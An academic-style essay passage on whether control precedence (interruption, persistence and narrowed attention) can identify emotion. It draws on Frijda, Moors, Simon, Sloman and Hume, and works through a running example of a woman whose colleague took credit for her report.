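One way to identify the kind of action readiness is to time people's movements, since someone already prepared to approach an object should be quicker to start a movement that brings it closer. In an early experiment by Solarz, participants saw pleasant and unpleasant words on cards fixed to a movable stage. They were faster to pull pleasant words towards themselves and push unpleasant ones away than to do the reverse. Later researchers replaced the cards with levers, joysticks and buttons, or had participants move a small figure, or manikin, on a screen.

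*Approach, avoidance, and affect* (Phaf, Mohr and colleagues, 2014) combined 29 such studies, with 81 measured effects and 1,538 participants. On average, people responded faster when the movement matched the stimulus, by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is a small to medium effect. The effect was about the same size for positive and negative stimuli.

The effect depended heavily on the instructions. It averaged 0.32 when participants had to judge whether the stimulus was good or bad, but only 0.06 when they had to respond to something else, such as whether an emotional face was a man's or a woman's. With the second kind of instruction, the effect was not significant in any of the separate analyses. Phaf and colleagues also saw signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. After they corrected for this, the effect in studies that drew attention to good and bad fell to 0.21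 for positive stimuli, 0.23 for negative ones and 0.34 in studies that had pooled the two.

Participants' responses also depended on what the movement meant to them. Pulling a card brings it closer, but pulling one's hand back from a spider increases the distance. When experimenters told people to move a joystick towards or away from a word on the screen, the usual pattern reversed, and people were faster to push towards good words and pull away from bad ones. In an experiment by Rinck and Becker, the instructions described pulling as moving away, but the picture grew larger as participants pulled. They responded as if pulling brought the picture nearer, so what they saw outweighed the instructions. Bamford and Ward (2008), in *Predispositions to approach and avoid are contextually sensitive and goal dependent*, used a touchscreen and likewise concluded that approach and avoidance are more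 abstract functions that produce a desired effect, rather than particular patterns of movement.

These results support Frijda's decision to define tendencies by their aims. They are evidence against some other researchers' view that seeing something good or bad directly triggers a particular arm movement, which Frijda's theory doesn't require. A participant who is sorting faces by gender may not appraise their expressions as relevant to any concern, in which case the theory predicts no change in readiness. But the experiments can't confirm much of the taxonomy, because they cover only approach and avoidance, and most of them use words and pictures that would hardly make anyone want to flee or attack.

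Reaction-time tasks are also of little use for judging one person. *Comparison of two reaction-time-based and one foraging-based behavioral approach-avoidance tasks*, a preregistered study of 168 people, found that scores on a joystick task and a manikin task were unrelated and that both had poor internal consistency. A foraging task that brought approach and avoidance into conflict gave more consistent scores, which were related to self-reported aggression and inhibition. If the woman were slow to pull a photograph of her colleague towards her, that would be weak evidence that she wanted to avoid him. Giving her something to gain by meeting him and seeing whether she goes would be more informative.

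### Fixed tendencies or the agent's own goals

Frijda also claimed that particular meanings regularly go with particular aims, as danger goes with avoidance. According to Scarantino, Frijda described these links as a "table of correspondences". This claim of regular links is harder to defend than the claim that emotional behaviour has aims.

Even the 1989 study found fairly loose links between readiness and emotion. Eder and Rothermund point out that it connected readiness to approach with eleven emotions, including sorrow, boredom, surprise and joy. Anger can also lead to either approach or avoidance. In *The Art of Anger*, researchers paired ordinary objects with angry or neutral faces outside participants' awareness, then measured how much physical effort participants put into winning the objects. Whether pairing an object with an angry face made it attractive depended on whether the situation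 offered a reward. In *On Angry Approach and Fearful Avoidance*, Bossuyt, Moors and De Houwer (2014) also found that tendencies to approach in anger and avoid in fear depend on the person's goals.

Agnes Moors, who co-wrote that study, had long worked within appraisal theory and had written about it with Frijda. In *Demystifying Emotions* (2022), she explains that she changed her mind partly because her own laboratory failed to confirm that appraisals produce the expected action tendencies. The failures were most marked when the researchers manipulated appraisals experimentally and measured the tendencies indirectly. In questionnaires, people may simply report what emotion words mean. Because these experiments avoid that problem, their failure is stronger evidence against Frijda's theory than another successful questionnaire study would be for it.

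Moors proposes that emotional behaviour comes from the same process as other behaviour. An agent detects a discrepancy between its situation and one of its goals. It can act to change the situation, change or abandon the goal, or reinterpret the situation so that the discrepancy disappears. It takes the option with the highest expected utility, which depends on how valuable the results would be and how likely they are. If the best option is to act, it chooses a particular action in the same way. It then compares the new situation with the goal, and the cycle starts again. Moors thinks that all this can happen automatically. The episodes people call emotional differ from others in the value of the goal at stake, and she doubts that this difference is deep enough to make emotion a scientific category.

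Her example of social exclusion shows how this differs from a table of correspondences. Exclusion from a group may threaten a person's status, which they could try to restore through aggression. It may also threaten their place in the group, which they could try to restore by being friendly. The person's inclination depends on which goal matters more to them and what they expect to work, so exclusion has no action tendency of its own.

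Eder and Hommel (2013), in *Anticipatory Control of Approach and Avoidance*, hold that the anticipated consequences of the behaviour cause approach and avoidance more than the stimulus does. OFAI, summarising the appraisal theory that Frijda favoured, instead describes the appraised event as driving the agent in an action tendency, whereas an intention draws the agent towards a goal state. The agent may then form intentions to achieve the action tendency's aim.

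The two theories make different predictions about the woman if opposing her colleague would defeat her own purpose. Suppose he controls the list of authors and will restore her name if she is pleasant to him, but she would permanently lose the credit if they quarrelled. If credit is what she values most, Moors would expect her to be inclined to be pleasant from the start. Frijda would expect her to be ready to oppose him as long as she blames him, even if a second readiness, to keep the peace, prevailed. Her final behaviour can't show which theory is right, because she may send the same polite email whether she is holding back an attack or never felt like attacking.

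To decide between the theories, researchers have to detect the inclination before it becomes an action. One way is transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls movement makes a muscle twitch. The twitch is stronger if the person is already preparing to use that muscle. Many psychologists assume that a fast process responds to the stimulus first and that a slower one, which takes account of goals, can only affect the response later. Moors, Boddez and De Houwer, in *The power of goal-directed processes* (2017), argued instead that the two processes often run in parallel and compete. The stimulation study *Early approach and avoidance tendencies can be goal-directed* supported their model.

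Frijda's theory can accommodate much of this. Appraisal already includes what a person can do about an event, and several states of readiness can compete, so exclusion might well make someone both hostile and eager to please. Frijda would find it harder to explain a woman who blames her colleague and thinks she could stand up to him, but has no readiness to oppose him at all, only because she would gain nothing by it. An early tendency to approach or avoid in the laboratory is quite different from such a case, so the experiments weaken the table of correspondences without refuting it.

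Moors's theory has more trouble explaining behaviour that seems to serve no goal, such as continuing to reproach someone who has already apologised. She allows that agents make mistakes, and thinks her theory can explain why emotional behaviour often looks irrational. But a judge who adopts it may be tempted to suppose a hidden goal behind every pointless act, just as a follower of Frijda may be tempted to suppose a hidden concern behind every emotion. Both need independent evidence for what they suppose. It is safer to record the agent's aim before naming the emotion, since both theories allow for the aim but disagree about what determines it.

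### Readiness without emotion

Correctly identifying the kind of readiness doesn't establish that a person has an emotion, since a typist can be ready to type without having one. This objection is older than Frijda's theory. Robert Leeper had treated emotions as motives, and in 1948 the psychologist Elizabeth Duffy complained that she could find nothing in his account to distinguish emotional processes from other motives.

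Simple learning machines make the objection more pressing. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually comes to choose the rewarded actions more often. Suppose a small neural network learns in this way to steer a dot through a maze while another dot chases it. When the pursuer comes near, the network tends to move its dot away, and when a wall blocks one route it takes another. These different actions serve a single aim, so by the criterion used for the woman, the network is ready to avoid the pursuer. If fear were only this kind of readiness, even such a simple network would have it.

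The objection can't be dismissed by replying that the network has no concern because its programmer chose the reward. Den Uyl and Frijda were willing to write a concern as a rule in a program that compares a preferred state with the current one, and a network trained to keep its distance does something similar. It is debatable whether this gives the network a lasting preference or only a current goal.

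In his last article, Frijda wrote that preparation for movement occurs in all animals and that its importance "goes far beyond emotions". He had already written in 1986 that readiness becomes emotional only if it "clamors for attention and execution", which is what he meant by control precedence. The network in the maze does nothing but flee, so its readiness has no other activity to interrupt.

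## Testing for control precedence

Suppose the dot in the maze also has to collect pellets, and the network stops collecting them whenever the pursuer comes near. Its readiness to flee then interrupts another activity, but a phone alarm also does this when it stops the music. Anyone judging whether this is control precedence therefore needs to know what else Frijda meant by taking control, and how it differs from doing the most important thing first.

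### Six things to look for

Frijda and colleagues treat control precedence as a set of features, most of which an observer can check separately. The last feature in the table, disregard of cost, comes from the law of closure rather than from their article.

| Feature | What a judge can look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The agent breaks off an activity it had not finished. | A man stops in mid-sentence when he hears his child scream. |
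| Priority over rival actions | The agent passes up something it would normally do, although the occasion is there. | A frightened hiker hurries past the view he came to see. |
| Persistence | The agent keeps going until it reaches a particular end state. | A mother searches all night for a missing child. |
| Resumption | The agent returns to the same aim after an obstacle or distraction. | A man answers a phone call in the middle of a quarrel, hangs up and carries on quarrelling. |
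| Narrowed attention | The agent notices what bears on its aim and misses other things. | A jealous man sees every glance his wife exchanges at a party and can't remember who else was there. |
| Disregard of cost | The agent carries on although it knows it is losing something it values. | An employee insults the manager who is about to decide on his promotion. |

All of these come in degrees. Frijda told Scarantino in 2014 that emotional actions differ considerably in how much precedence they get when several actions compete, and that some "suffer no delay". He also said that a state of readiness can last as long as its aim requires, whether in a brief infatuation or a lifelong passion.

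Frijda's own example of persistence, the person who keeps making reproaches after an apology, is more complicated than the mother's search, which ends when she finds the child. Either the reproachful person wanted something other than an apology, such as to hurt the offender, or his readiness has outlasted its aim. A judge has to find out which, because only the second case would be hard to explain as the ordinary pursuit of a goal.

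Frijda and colleagues also cite a finding that violent marital fights involve more stab wounds than the average knife killing. This suggests that the attackers kept stabbing well after it could achieve anything, though the two kinds of killing may differ in other ways.

Control precedence can also affect attention while the agent is doing something else. Frijda and colleagues write that a person who has just fallen in love keeps thinking of the loved one, even while tying their shoelaces, or notices that a walk has led past the loved one's house. An observer who only checked whether the shoelaces were tied would miss these thoughts.

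Narrowed attention is easy to mistake for a sensible response to lack of time. In an example from Scarantino, people who wake up to find their house on fire may run out without their coats, forgetting that it is freezing outside. He points out that someone who has to act fast can't consider everything, so ignoring some of the available information may be rational. Overlooking the obvious is stronger evidence of control precedence when the person has plenty of time.

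### Do the features go together?

A loud bang interrupts almost everyone, but only briefly, while a grudge can last for years and rarely interrupt anything. In *The structure of subjective emotional intensity* (1994), Joep Sonnemans and Frijda examined how far features such as interruption and duration vary together. They collected 222 instances of emotion. The people who had experienced them filled in a questionnaire about each emotion's intensity and drew a diagram of its course over time.

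A statistical analysis sorted the answers into six groups that were partly independent of one another. The first covered how strong and drastic the urge to act was and how drastic the person's actions were. The second covered how long the emotion lasted and how long it took to begin and to peak, and the third covered how much the person recalled and relived it afterwards. These three correspond roughly to urge, persistence and preoccupation. The remaining groups covered bodily changes and a feeling of passivity, changes in beliefs and long-term behaviour, and how intense the emotion felt overall. Most of the other groups correlated moderately with this overall intensity.

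An urge can be drastic but short, or mild but recurrent, so a judge who observes one feature of control precedence can't assume the others are present. Felt intensity isn't a good substitute for observing them either. Frijda and colleagues report that the sum of people's ratings of these features in a past episode correlates with how intense they say the emotion was. They suggest that the features cause the felt intensity. But people who remember an episode as intense may also rate everything else about it more highly, which would produce the same correlation.

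Experiments on attention avoid this problem because they don't rely on memory. In the emotional Stroop task, people have to name the colour of a printed word and ignore its meaning. Anxious people in particular tend to take longer when the word is threatening. In a 2005 study, Steven Most and colleagues asked people to find one target in a rapid stream of pictures that also included an irrelevant picture before the target. People missed the target more often when an unpleasant picture came two places before it than when a neutral one did. People could reduce the effect by changing how they searched, though some managed this better than others.

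The pictures captured participants' attention even though they were trying to attend to something else, which is one part of what Frijda meant by control precedence. But the capture lasted only a fraction of a second, and neither task tests whether people persist in anything or return to it after an interruption.

### The law of closure

In the 1988 article, Frijda connected control precedence with his law of closure. According to this law, an agent experiencing an emotion treats its judgement of the event as absolute, and disregards the demands of other goals and anything that would make the event seem less important. If the woman is furious, she sees what her colleague did as outrageous, not as moderately bad by the standards of the office, and she disregards the fact that her own report is due on Friday.

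The part about other goals largely follows from Frijda's definition of emotion, so a judge who has already noted that the woman dropped her work can't count this again as confirmation of the law. If her judgement also became absolute, that could count as confirmation, because the definition doesn't require it. A father's readiness to help his daughter when she cuts her finger may take precedence over an important meeting even though he knows the cut is small. Cases like his count against the law, or at least show that it describes a tendency with exceptions.

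A judge can test for an absolute judgement by comparing what the woman thinks now with what she thought before. Suppose she once ranked taking credit for a report well below bullying as a form of misconduct. If she now insists that nothing could be worse, her standard has shifted. The judge can also remind her that the colleague has helped her for ten years. If her judgement is absolute, she may admit this but find that it makes no difference.

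This part of the law is in slight tension with the law of comparative feeling, which says that the strength of an emotion depends on what the agent compares the event with. The two are compatible if comparisons affect an emotion mainly while it is forming. In that case, a judge should expect the reminder about the ten years to work better before the woman has become furious than afterwards.

### Why an agent would need interrupting

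The idea of emotion as interruption owes much to Herbert Simon. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) started from the observation that people have many needs but can attend to only a few things at a time. Most computer models of thinking at the time pursued one overall goal. For example, a program for walking to an address would call up another for walking a block, which would call up the individual steps, so everything the system did served the walk. In people, however, hunger, fear or a sudden movement can interrupt what they are doing at any point.

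Simon pointed out that an agent can serve several needs without emotion. It can queue new goals until it has finished the current one, or give each goal a fixed share of its time. It can also look for actions that satisfy several requirements at once, as does the gentleman in Simon's example who wants dinner but also wants to dress for it. Queues work well as long as a need arises some time before it becomes critical. Hunger usually does, because the body stores food, but someone who sees a stone flying towards them has no time to finish what they are doing.

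For such cases the agent needs an interrupt system, a process that monitors almost continuously for conditions that can't wait and can set aside whatever the agent is doing. The agent may resume the earlier activity later or abandon it. Simon described three sources of interruption: events in the surroundings, such as loud noises; bodily needs that have passed a threshold; and associations in memory, which can make a person anxious when nothing has happened around them.

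Simon identified emotion with the interruption mechanism, but his own examples show that this is too broad. EPAM, a computer model of rote learning, could break off its work on one syllable when the apparatus presented the next, and it would be strange to call that an emotion. The theory may also be too narrow. Simon admitted in a footnote that it probably didn't account for intense aesthetic emotion, such as a listener may feel during a piece of music, where nothing seems to be interrupted.

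Simon's theory also explains less of control precedence than it may seem to. By resumption, Simon meant going back to the activity that the emotion interrupted, whereas Frijda meant going back to the emotional activity after something else has interrupted it. The woman fits Simon's description when she returns to her paragraph, and Frijda's when she leaves it again to compose a reply to her colleague.

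Simon thought that behaviour usually stays organised after an interruption. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft stops what he is doing and carries out a long, well-organised series of actions. Behaviour becomes disorganised when the stimulus keeps interrupting the response it set off. Simon expected practice to make interruptions rarer. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while an experienced cyclist can ride and talk. So if an agent is new to a task, frequent interruptions may show only that it hasn't yet learned to do two things at once.

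Others developed Simon's idea and brought it closer to Frijda's. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) looked at conflicts among an agent's own motives. They argued that satisfying or violating one motive, or merely imagining doing so, can disturb the processes that the agent's other motives produce. An agent with several motives could therefore become distracted without any emergency in its surroundings.

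The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird proposed in 1987 that the mind consists of separate modules and that emotions coordinate them. When the prospects of a plan change sharply, a simple signal locks the whole system into one of about five modes: happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger or disgust. Each mode favours certain actions and tends to suppress the other modes. This locking helps to explain why emotions last longer than a brief interruption would.

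Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, objected that the prospects of people's plans change all day, mostly without emotion. Oatley and Johnson-Laird could reply that only changes to important plans count, but people can also revise plans for very important goals attentively and without emotion. Beaudoin and Sloman similarly thought Frijda's theory was so general that it described motivation as a whole, and they quoted his remark that nobody can draw a sharp line between emotion and motivation.

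### Telling precedence from ordinary priority

Beaudoin and Sloman's answer to this problem is also useful for testing Frijda's theory. They distinguish a goal's importance, urgency and insistence. Its importance depends on what the agent cares about, or on what the goal helps the agent achieve. Its urgency depends on time. At a quarter to five, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes before it is too late, while a student who loses five points for each day an essay is late faces a penalty that grows gradually.

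Insistence is the tendency of a goal to get the agent's attention in the first place. Aaron Sloman supposed that a filter protects an agent's limited attention while the agent is busy with something important. Fully assessing every new goal would take up attention, so the filter relies on a fast, rough estimate of how important and urgent the goal is. Because this estimate can be wrong, a goal may keep getting through the filter even after the agent has properly assessed and rejected it.

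An agent that ranks its goals by importance and urgency and pursues the top one needs no special control. It may still switch tasks suddenly, then stay with the new task for a long time because nothing more important comes up. Control precedence becomes the better explanation when the agent's attention or behaviour departs from its own ranking. UCSD's *Emotion Research*, an overview of computer models of emotion, describes Sloman's examples of grief and excited anticipation, in which people find it hard to concentrate on tasks they themselves give higher priority.

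An agent can also act against its own beliefs. Scarantino notes that someone with a phobia may avoid a snake out of fear even though they don't believe it is dangerous. This avoidance continues after the reason for it has gone, whereas a reweighing of goals should change as soon as the agent realizes there is no danger.

Scarantino, who built a philosophical theory on Frijda's, makes a related point with two imaginary men who meet an escaped tiger at a circus. Regular Matt is a bank employee, and Twin Matt is a marine trained not to become afraid in danger. Both believe the tiger is dangerous, want to get away and run. Scarantino argues that the same beliefs and desires can thus lead to an emotional action in one man and an unemotional one in the other. Someone who saw only the running could hardly tell them apart. But suppose a keeper then locks the tiger in a cage and both men see him do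 it. If Twin Matt stops and asks whether anyone is hurt, while Regular Matt keeps running although he knows the cage is locked, the difference becomes visible.

Persistence can have other explanations, and a judge has to exclude these before relying on it:

- The agent may not know that the reason has gone. Regular Matt may not have seen the bolt.
- The agent may have a further reason. A person who continues to reproach someone after an apology may think the apology insincere, or want to warn other people.
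- The agent may be slow to stop anything it has started. Someone who can't leave a crossword unfinished may show the same reluctance to leave a quarrel.

The first two require evidence about what the agent knows and wants. The third requires a comparison with how the same agent stops activities that do not affect its concerns. For example, the network in the maze might keep moving its dot away after the pursuer has vanished only because its training included no empty mazes. In that case, it would have just as much trouble stopping any other activity.

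### When the woman puts the report down

Suppose the woman gets the news on Wednesday afternoon and has until five o'clock that day to dispute authorship. She stops writing, spends an hour on a complaint, sends it and goes back to her report, which is due on Friday. The deadline explains why she interrupted her work and put the complaint first. Someone who felt nothing about the theft and only wanted the record to be right could have spent the afternoon the same way.

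Thursday is more informative. By then the complaint is in, she can do nothing more until the committee meets, and she has decided to finish the report. If she works steadily, the judge has no evidence of control precedence beyond what the deadline explains. If she opens the colleague's message eleven times before lunch, and twice starts a reply she has resolved not to send, her attention isn't following her decision. The evidence is stronger still if she gives her phone to a friend so that she can't look at the message. She would hardly do this unless she wanted to write the report and expected something to stop her.

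The version history of her document can show how often she stopped working and for how long, so a judge needn't rely on her memory. The judge should compare that day with other working days, and ideally with one that followed an equally complicated but harmless interruption, such as having to rebook a trip. If she was just as restless on those days, the theft may have little to do with her restlessness.

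Changing the stakes can also help. Suppose her manager offers her a large bonus for delivering the report on Thursday evening. If she was rereading the message because she had nothing more valuable to do, she should now stop. If she wants the bonus, tries to work and still can't leave the message alone, ordinary priority is a poor explanation. The test is less informative if she turns the bonus down, because she may value the credit more than the money.

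Suppose she tells a friend on Wednesday that a correction and a public apology would settle the matter. On Friday, the committee restores her name and the colleague apologises in front of the whole department. If she accepts the apology as sincere and agrees that there is nothing left to ask for, but is still listing the colleague's faults to him an hour later, neither the deadline nor her stated aim explains her behaviour. This would be the strongest evidence of control precedence in the episode.

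She might also have handed in the report on time, with no unnecessary pauses since Wednesday. A judge could then say that her readiness to oppose him hadn't visibly taken control of her work, but would need other evidence to conclude that she wasn't angry.

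## When control precedence and emotion come apart

If the woman works on her report without a pause and hands it in on time, she may not be angry. Or she may be holding her anger in, or it may have become a quiet habit of keeping her colleague at a distance. If she keeps breaking off her work, it may be because she skipped lunch. Anyone who uses control precedence to judge whether she is angry has to account for all of these cases.

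### Holding an emotion in check

Three of Frijda's laws concern regulation, in which a person weakens, delays or redirects their own emotional response. By the law of care for consequence, the woman's urge to shout at her colleague comes with an urge to avoid the consequences, so she may only speak a little sharply or not answer his greeting. Frijda told Scarantino that people often regulate themselves automatically because they have learned what their actions usually lead to. He named only one exception, the rare emotion that nobody controls at all, as in a blind frenzy. But earlier in the interview he said that unexpected events can set off rash actions that often escape regulation, so the exceptions may not be so rare.

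The other two laws concern how people see the event. According to the law of lightest load, people tend towards the view that hurts least, so the woman may decide that her colleague forgot to add her name. According to the law of greatest gain, they tend towards the view with the most emotional gain. Anger can make other people give way, and a grievance can bring sympathy, so she may prefer to believe the theft was deliberate, although that thought hurts more. A judge can use these two laws to explain either view afterwards, and so should estimate beforehand how much each view would hurt her and what she would gain from it.

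Frijda knew about the lightest load from experience. He told Scarantino that the war had given him "unasked-for training in warding off emotions" and in trying to neutralise what events meant. In experiments described by Gross (1998), people found a distressing film less stressful when they were led to view it less negatively. Frijda and other theorists built this idea into their theories, but Gross found surprisingly weak evidence that such strategies reduce negative emotion. The film research also shows only that people can take a milder view when an experimenter leads them to it, whereas the law of lightest load is the stronger claim that they tend to do so by themselves.

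For a judge, changing one's view of an event is different from restraining one's response to it. If the woman comes to believe that her colleague forgot her name, her readiness to oppose him should fade, leaving no hidden anger to look for. But she may be just as angry if she still believes he stole the report and says nothing.

Frijda and colleagues explain this kind of restraint by pointing out that a single event can affect several concerns. The smell of roast lamb may make someone hungry while the thought of the dead lamb puts them off. Each appraisal arouses its own state of readiness, and these states affect one another because they share one body and limited attention. They may add up, as when a person is attractive for being both clever and beautiful. They may block each other, as when an animal that is both drawn to a place and afraid of it stops halfway. One may override the other,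 as when an animal that expects a shock stays away from its young. Or the agent may find a compromise, if it has learned how, such as sharing something that two people want.

Restraint can arise in two ways on this account. The agent may appraise the likely results of its own action as bad, which arouses a readiness to stop or weaken that action. Or a second state may weaken the first without being aimed at restraint. For example, a man is angry because his wife has just been unkind to him, but his fondness for her and his wish for a pleasant evening weaken his anger. Similarly, fear of retaliation can hold back anger, shame can hold back fear, and the thought of a hangover can hold back the desire for a drink.

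David Hume argued something similar in the eighteenth century in *Of the will and direct passions*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He wrote that "nothing can oppose or retard the impulse of passion, but a contrary impulse". He thought reason can tell people what will follow from an action, but that this makes no difference to them unless they care about the outcome. Scarantino, in *Exploring the Roles of Emotions in Self-Control*, likewise argues that emotions can help self-control as much as they impair it, and that people should learn to use the right ones instead of taming them all.

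Frijda and colleagues support their theory with examples and with research on the brain networks that interrupt and suppress actions, but they report no experiment in which restraint disappeared once the competing emotion was gone. They also think deliberation helps when impulses alone can't settle a conflict. A second state of readiness is therefore a likely cause of restraint, but it may not be the only one.

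A second impulse does not always calm the first. Hume thought that conflicting passions usually stir people up, and that the stronger passion absorbs the extra agitation, which is why forbidden things are attractive. But he also thought that the good and bad sides of a single event can cancel out and leave a person calm. Suppose the woman is hurt by the theft but flattered that her report was worth stealing. If Hume is right, she might feel neither emotion for long. On Frijda and colleagues' account, we would expect her to feel ambivalent or to waver.

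Frijda's principle of passion requires only that a state of readiness tend to take precedence, not that it succeed, so an emotion that someone restrains can still meet his test. A judge should therefore look for a tendency to act that something else is holding back. This tendency may show in fragments of action, as in the tense person Frijda and colleagues describe, who glares and clenches their fists but leans backwards, away from the confrontation.

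The judge can also change the consequences of showing anger. If the woman is holding back because she dreads a scene in front of her manager, she should behave differently once the manager has left the room. If she is just as friendly to her colleague when they are alone, the judge should give up that explanation. The judge could always suppose that something else is now restraining her, and so should decide in advance which consequences to remove and how many attempts to make. Even if she looks calm and has a reason to be angry, the judge should conclude that she is holding anger in only if there are independent signs of a readiness to oppose her colleague and these signs grow stronger when the restraint weakens.

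The state that restrains her may also be an emotion. If she is so afraid of losing her job that she can think of nothing else during the meeting, her fear has control precedence.

### Hume's calm passions

A person can also be calm without restraining anything. Hume, in *Of the Passions*, divided passions and similar states into calm ones, such as the sense of beauty, and violent ones, such as love, hatred, grief and joy. He admitted the division was "far from being exact", because poetry and music can stir intense feeling, while love or grief can become too faint to notice.

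In discussing the will, Hume described calm desires that are real passions but are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". His examples include benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. Because these desires cause no disturbance, people mistake them for reason. A father who saves for years for his daughter's education may think he is only being sensible, but according to Hume, his reasoning would not move him to save if he did not care about her.

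Hume warned against confusing a passion's violence, which is how much it agitates a person, with its strength, which is how much it influences what the person does. A passion that has become "a settled principle of action" commonly causes no agitation, because habit and its own force have made everything else give way. Hume thought that violent passions generally influence people more, but that calm ones, helped by reflection and resolution, can often control violent ones at their most furious, which he called strength of mind.

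Suppose five years have passed since the theft. The woman sleeps well and rarely thinks about her colleague. But she never shows him a draft, she turns down every panel he is on, and when asked to suggest a speaker, she names someone else. She regards this as ordinary prudence, but Hume would probably call it calm resentment.

If this resentment is an emotion, control precedence can't be part of the definition of emotion. The resentment influences what she does year after year, but it doesn't interrupt her work, narrow her attention or pull her back after a distraction. It interrupts nothing because it is so strong that nothing has opposed it, so the case shouldn't be dismissed as a faint emotion.

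One reply is that Hume's calm passions are lasting sentiments, whereas Frijda defined emotional episodes. The love of life and kindness to children look very much like what Frijda called concerns. Hume also used "passion" more broadly than people now use "emotion", and he often kept "emotion" for the felt agitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people use "emotion" for both occurrences, such as panic, and dispositions, such as hostility, so everyday language doesn't settle the matter.

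This reply works for the five years as a whole but not for everything that happens in them. One morning the woman reads an invitation, sees her colleague's name on the list of speakers and calmly declines. This is an episode, because an event has affected something she cares about and made her ready to avoid him. She has acted on that readiness without any agitation.

A defender of Frijda could answer that control precedence comes in degrees, and that declining the invitation had a little of it because the woman stopped what she was doing for a minute. A typist who glances up at a noise also stops briefly, though, and Frijda never said how much precedence an emotion requires. The answer is more convincing if we consider each feature of control precedence separately. The woman's resentment persists and takes priority over attractive alternatives, even though it hardly interrupts anything.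 But a mere policy can be just as persistent. For example, she might also have a rule against flying on Fridays and keep it without any emotion.

Hume's account suggests how to tell a calm passion from a policy. He observed that obstacles make a passion more violent, and that something good or bad that leaves people calm when it is remote can agitate them when it is near. Suppose the manager assigns the colleague to the woman's project. If she had only been following a policy, she should find this inconvenient and make new arrangements. If she lies awake composing objections, she was probably resentful all along. But her sleepless night shows only that she is having an emotional episode now, not that she had one each time she quietly declined an invitation.

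The remaining reply is that Frijda's definition was never meant to cover everything people call emotion. As he pointed out, the word has no agreed definition, so a theorist may reasonably pick out a narrower class of states if it is useful to group them together. States with control precedence are useful to group because they disrupt other tasks, can outlast the reasons for them and often need restraining. The woman's calm resentment has none of these features. Frijda and colleagues also recognise that an emotion can affect later behaviour, since a state of readiness may lead someone to plan an action and carry it out later, "even when control precedence has decayed".

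This seems to me the best of the replies, but a judge who accepts it can no longer infer from a lack of control precedence that emotion has no influence on what someone does. In the woman's case, the judge should say that she had no episode of anger by Frijda's criteria when she declined the invitation, but that a lasting resentment probably explains why she declined.

### Regret, nostalgia and art

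The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists regret and nostalgia with panic, rage and religious awe among emotions that seem to have nothing of substance in common. Some of them fit Frijda's definition only some of the time. A man who lies awake regretting the sale of the family house can't keep his mind on anything else, but his occasional regret that he never learned the piano may not interrupt him at all. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to assess the particular episode, whatever the emotion is called.

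Nostalgia poses a different difficulty because it may produce little action. Frijda and colleagues describe it as pain softened by the memory of past happiness, together with pleasure softened by regret that the happiness has gone. Someone who longs for their childhood home as it was can't go back to it, so the longing is more likely to show in their thoughts, and in whether they keep returning to old photographs when they had meant to tidy them away.

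Frijda had already suspected that emotions towards art might be an exception to his theory. In *Emotion Refinement* (Frijda and Sundararajan, 2007), he and Louise Sundararajan took up William James's distinction between coarse emotions, such as terror at meeting a bear, and subtler ones. They held that almost any emotion can take a refined form, in which people feel strongly but show little, stay somewhat detached from the event and are aware of their own experience. One of their examples comes from Isak Dinesen's story "Babette's Feast". Most of the guests at a magnificent dinner drift into happiness and hardly notice the food. One guest, a general, feels a refined emotion as he recognises the wine, remembers a dinner in Paris long ago and thinks about how he has failed the hopes of his youth.

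Frijda and Sundararajan write that refined emotions "lose their urgency" but are still made up of appraisals and modes of action readiness. The readiness may be entirely virtual, as when a reader sitting still feels an urge to soar or float but has no intention of moving. This differs from holding an emotion in, because the reader isn't suppressing a movement that would come out if the consequences were removed.

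Evidence for a purely mental readiness to act is much harder to find. Frijda and Sundararajan rely on people's reports and on research on mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. This research shows that a brain can represent an action without carrying it out, but not that someone reading a poem is ready to act in the way an angry person is.

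Attention is a better test. Someone so absorbed in a quartet that they don't hear their phone, and who is annoyed when a neighbour whispers, shows some control precedence even though they are only listening. If another listener is moved but could easily stop and answer an email, the judge can say that they have a refined emotion in Frijda's later sense, but not an emotion by his original definition. Novels and films raise a further problem because the events in them never happened.

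### Hunger, itches and cravings

Conversely, bodily urges such as hunger and itching seem to have control precedence, though few people would call them emotions. A hungry person breaks off work to look for food, notices smells from the kitchen and resumes the search after a phone call. An itch can be even harder to ignore.

Appraisal doesn't exclude bodily urges such as hunger and itches from the emotions, because Frijda and colleagues count finding something unpleasant as an appraisal, and an itch is unpleasant. Concerns don't exclude them either, since people care about staying fed and free of discomfort. Frijda and colleagues even use an itch as an example of an impulse that people regulate, since someone holding a cup of hot coffee would do better to put it down before scratching. They also say that all impulsive actions are emotional actions. That would make scratching an itch an emotional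 action, which is much broader than the ordinary use of the word.

Scarantino suggests that causes inside the body mostly set off drives such as hunger, whereas external events mostly set off emotions, though a memory can make someone angry in an empty room and the smell of bread can make a person hungry. The psychologist Dalbir Bindra rejected this distinction in 1969, along with attempts to separate emotions from drives by how much they arouse or disorganise people. He argued that hunger and fear both arise when a bodily state combines with a suitable stimulus, such as the smell of food or the sight of a predator, and that both make the animal attend to certain things and favour certain actions. Scarantino concludes that whether to put drives and emotions in one category depends largely on which choice makes for better theories.

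Requiring an emotion to have a particular object would not help much. It would exclude hunger, since a hungry person will usually accept any food, and include the woman's anger, which she can't satisfy by quarrelling with a stranger. But it would also exclude some emotions, because Frijda's list of states of readiness includes exuberant joy and apathy, which have no particular object. Another proposal is that emotion begins only when a routine response fails. This would exclude an itch that a person can scratch, but perhaps not the same itch under a plaster cast.

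Hume made a more promising distinction. He wrote that most passions arise from something good or bad, but that hunger, lust and a few other appetites "produce good and evil, and proceed not from them". A sandwich is good to the woman because she is hungry, but the theft was bad for her before she became angry, because she already cared about credit. To tell an emotion from an appetite, a judge can ask whether the event would have mattered to the person without the urge.

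Hume grouped the desire to punish one's enemies with hunger, which complicates the test. He had a point, because the woman may enjoy seeing her colleague embarrassed only because she resents him. The judge should therefore apply the question to the event that started the episode, not to whatever the person has come to want since. Her anger then passes the test, because it began with a real setback to something she cared about.

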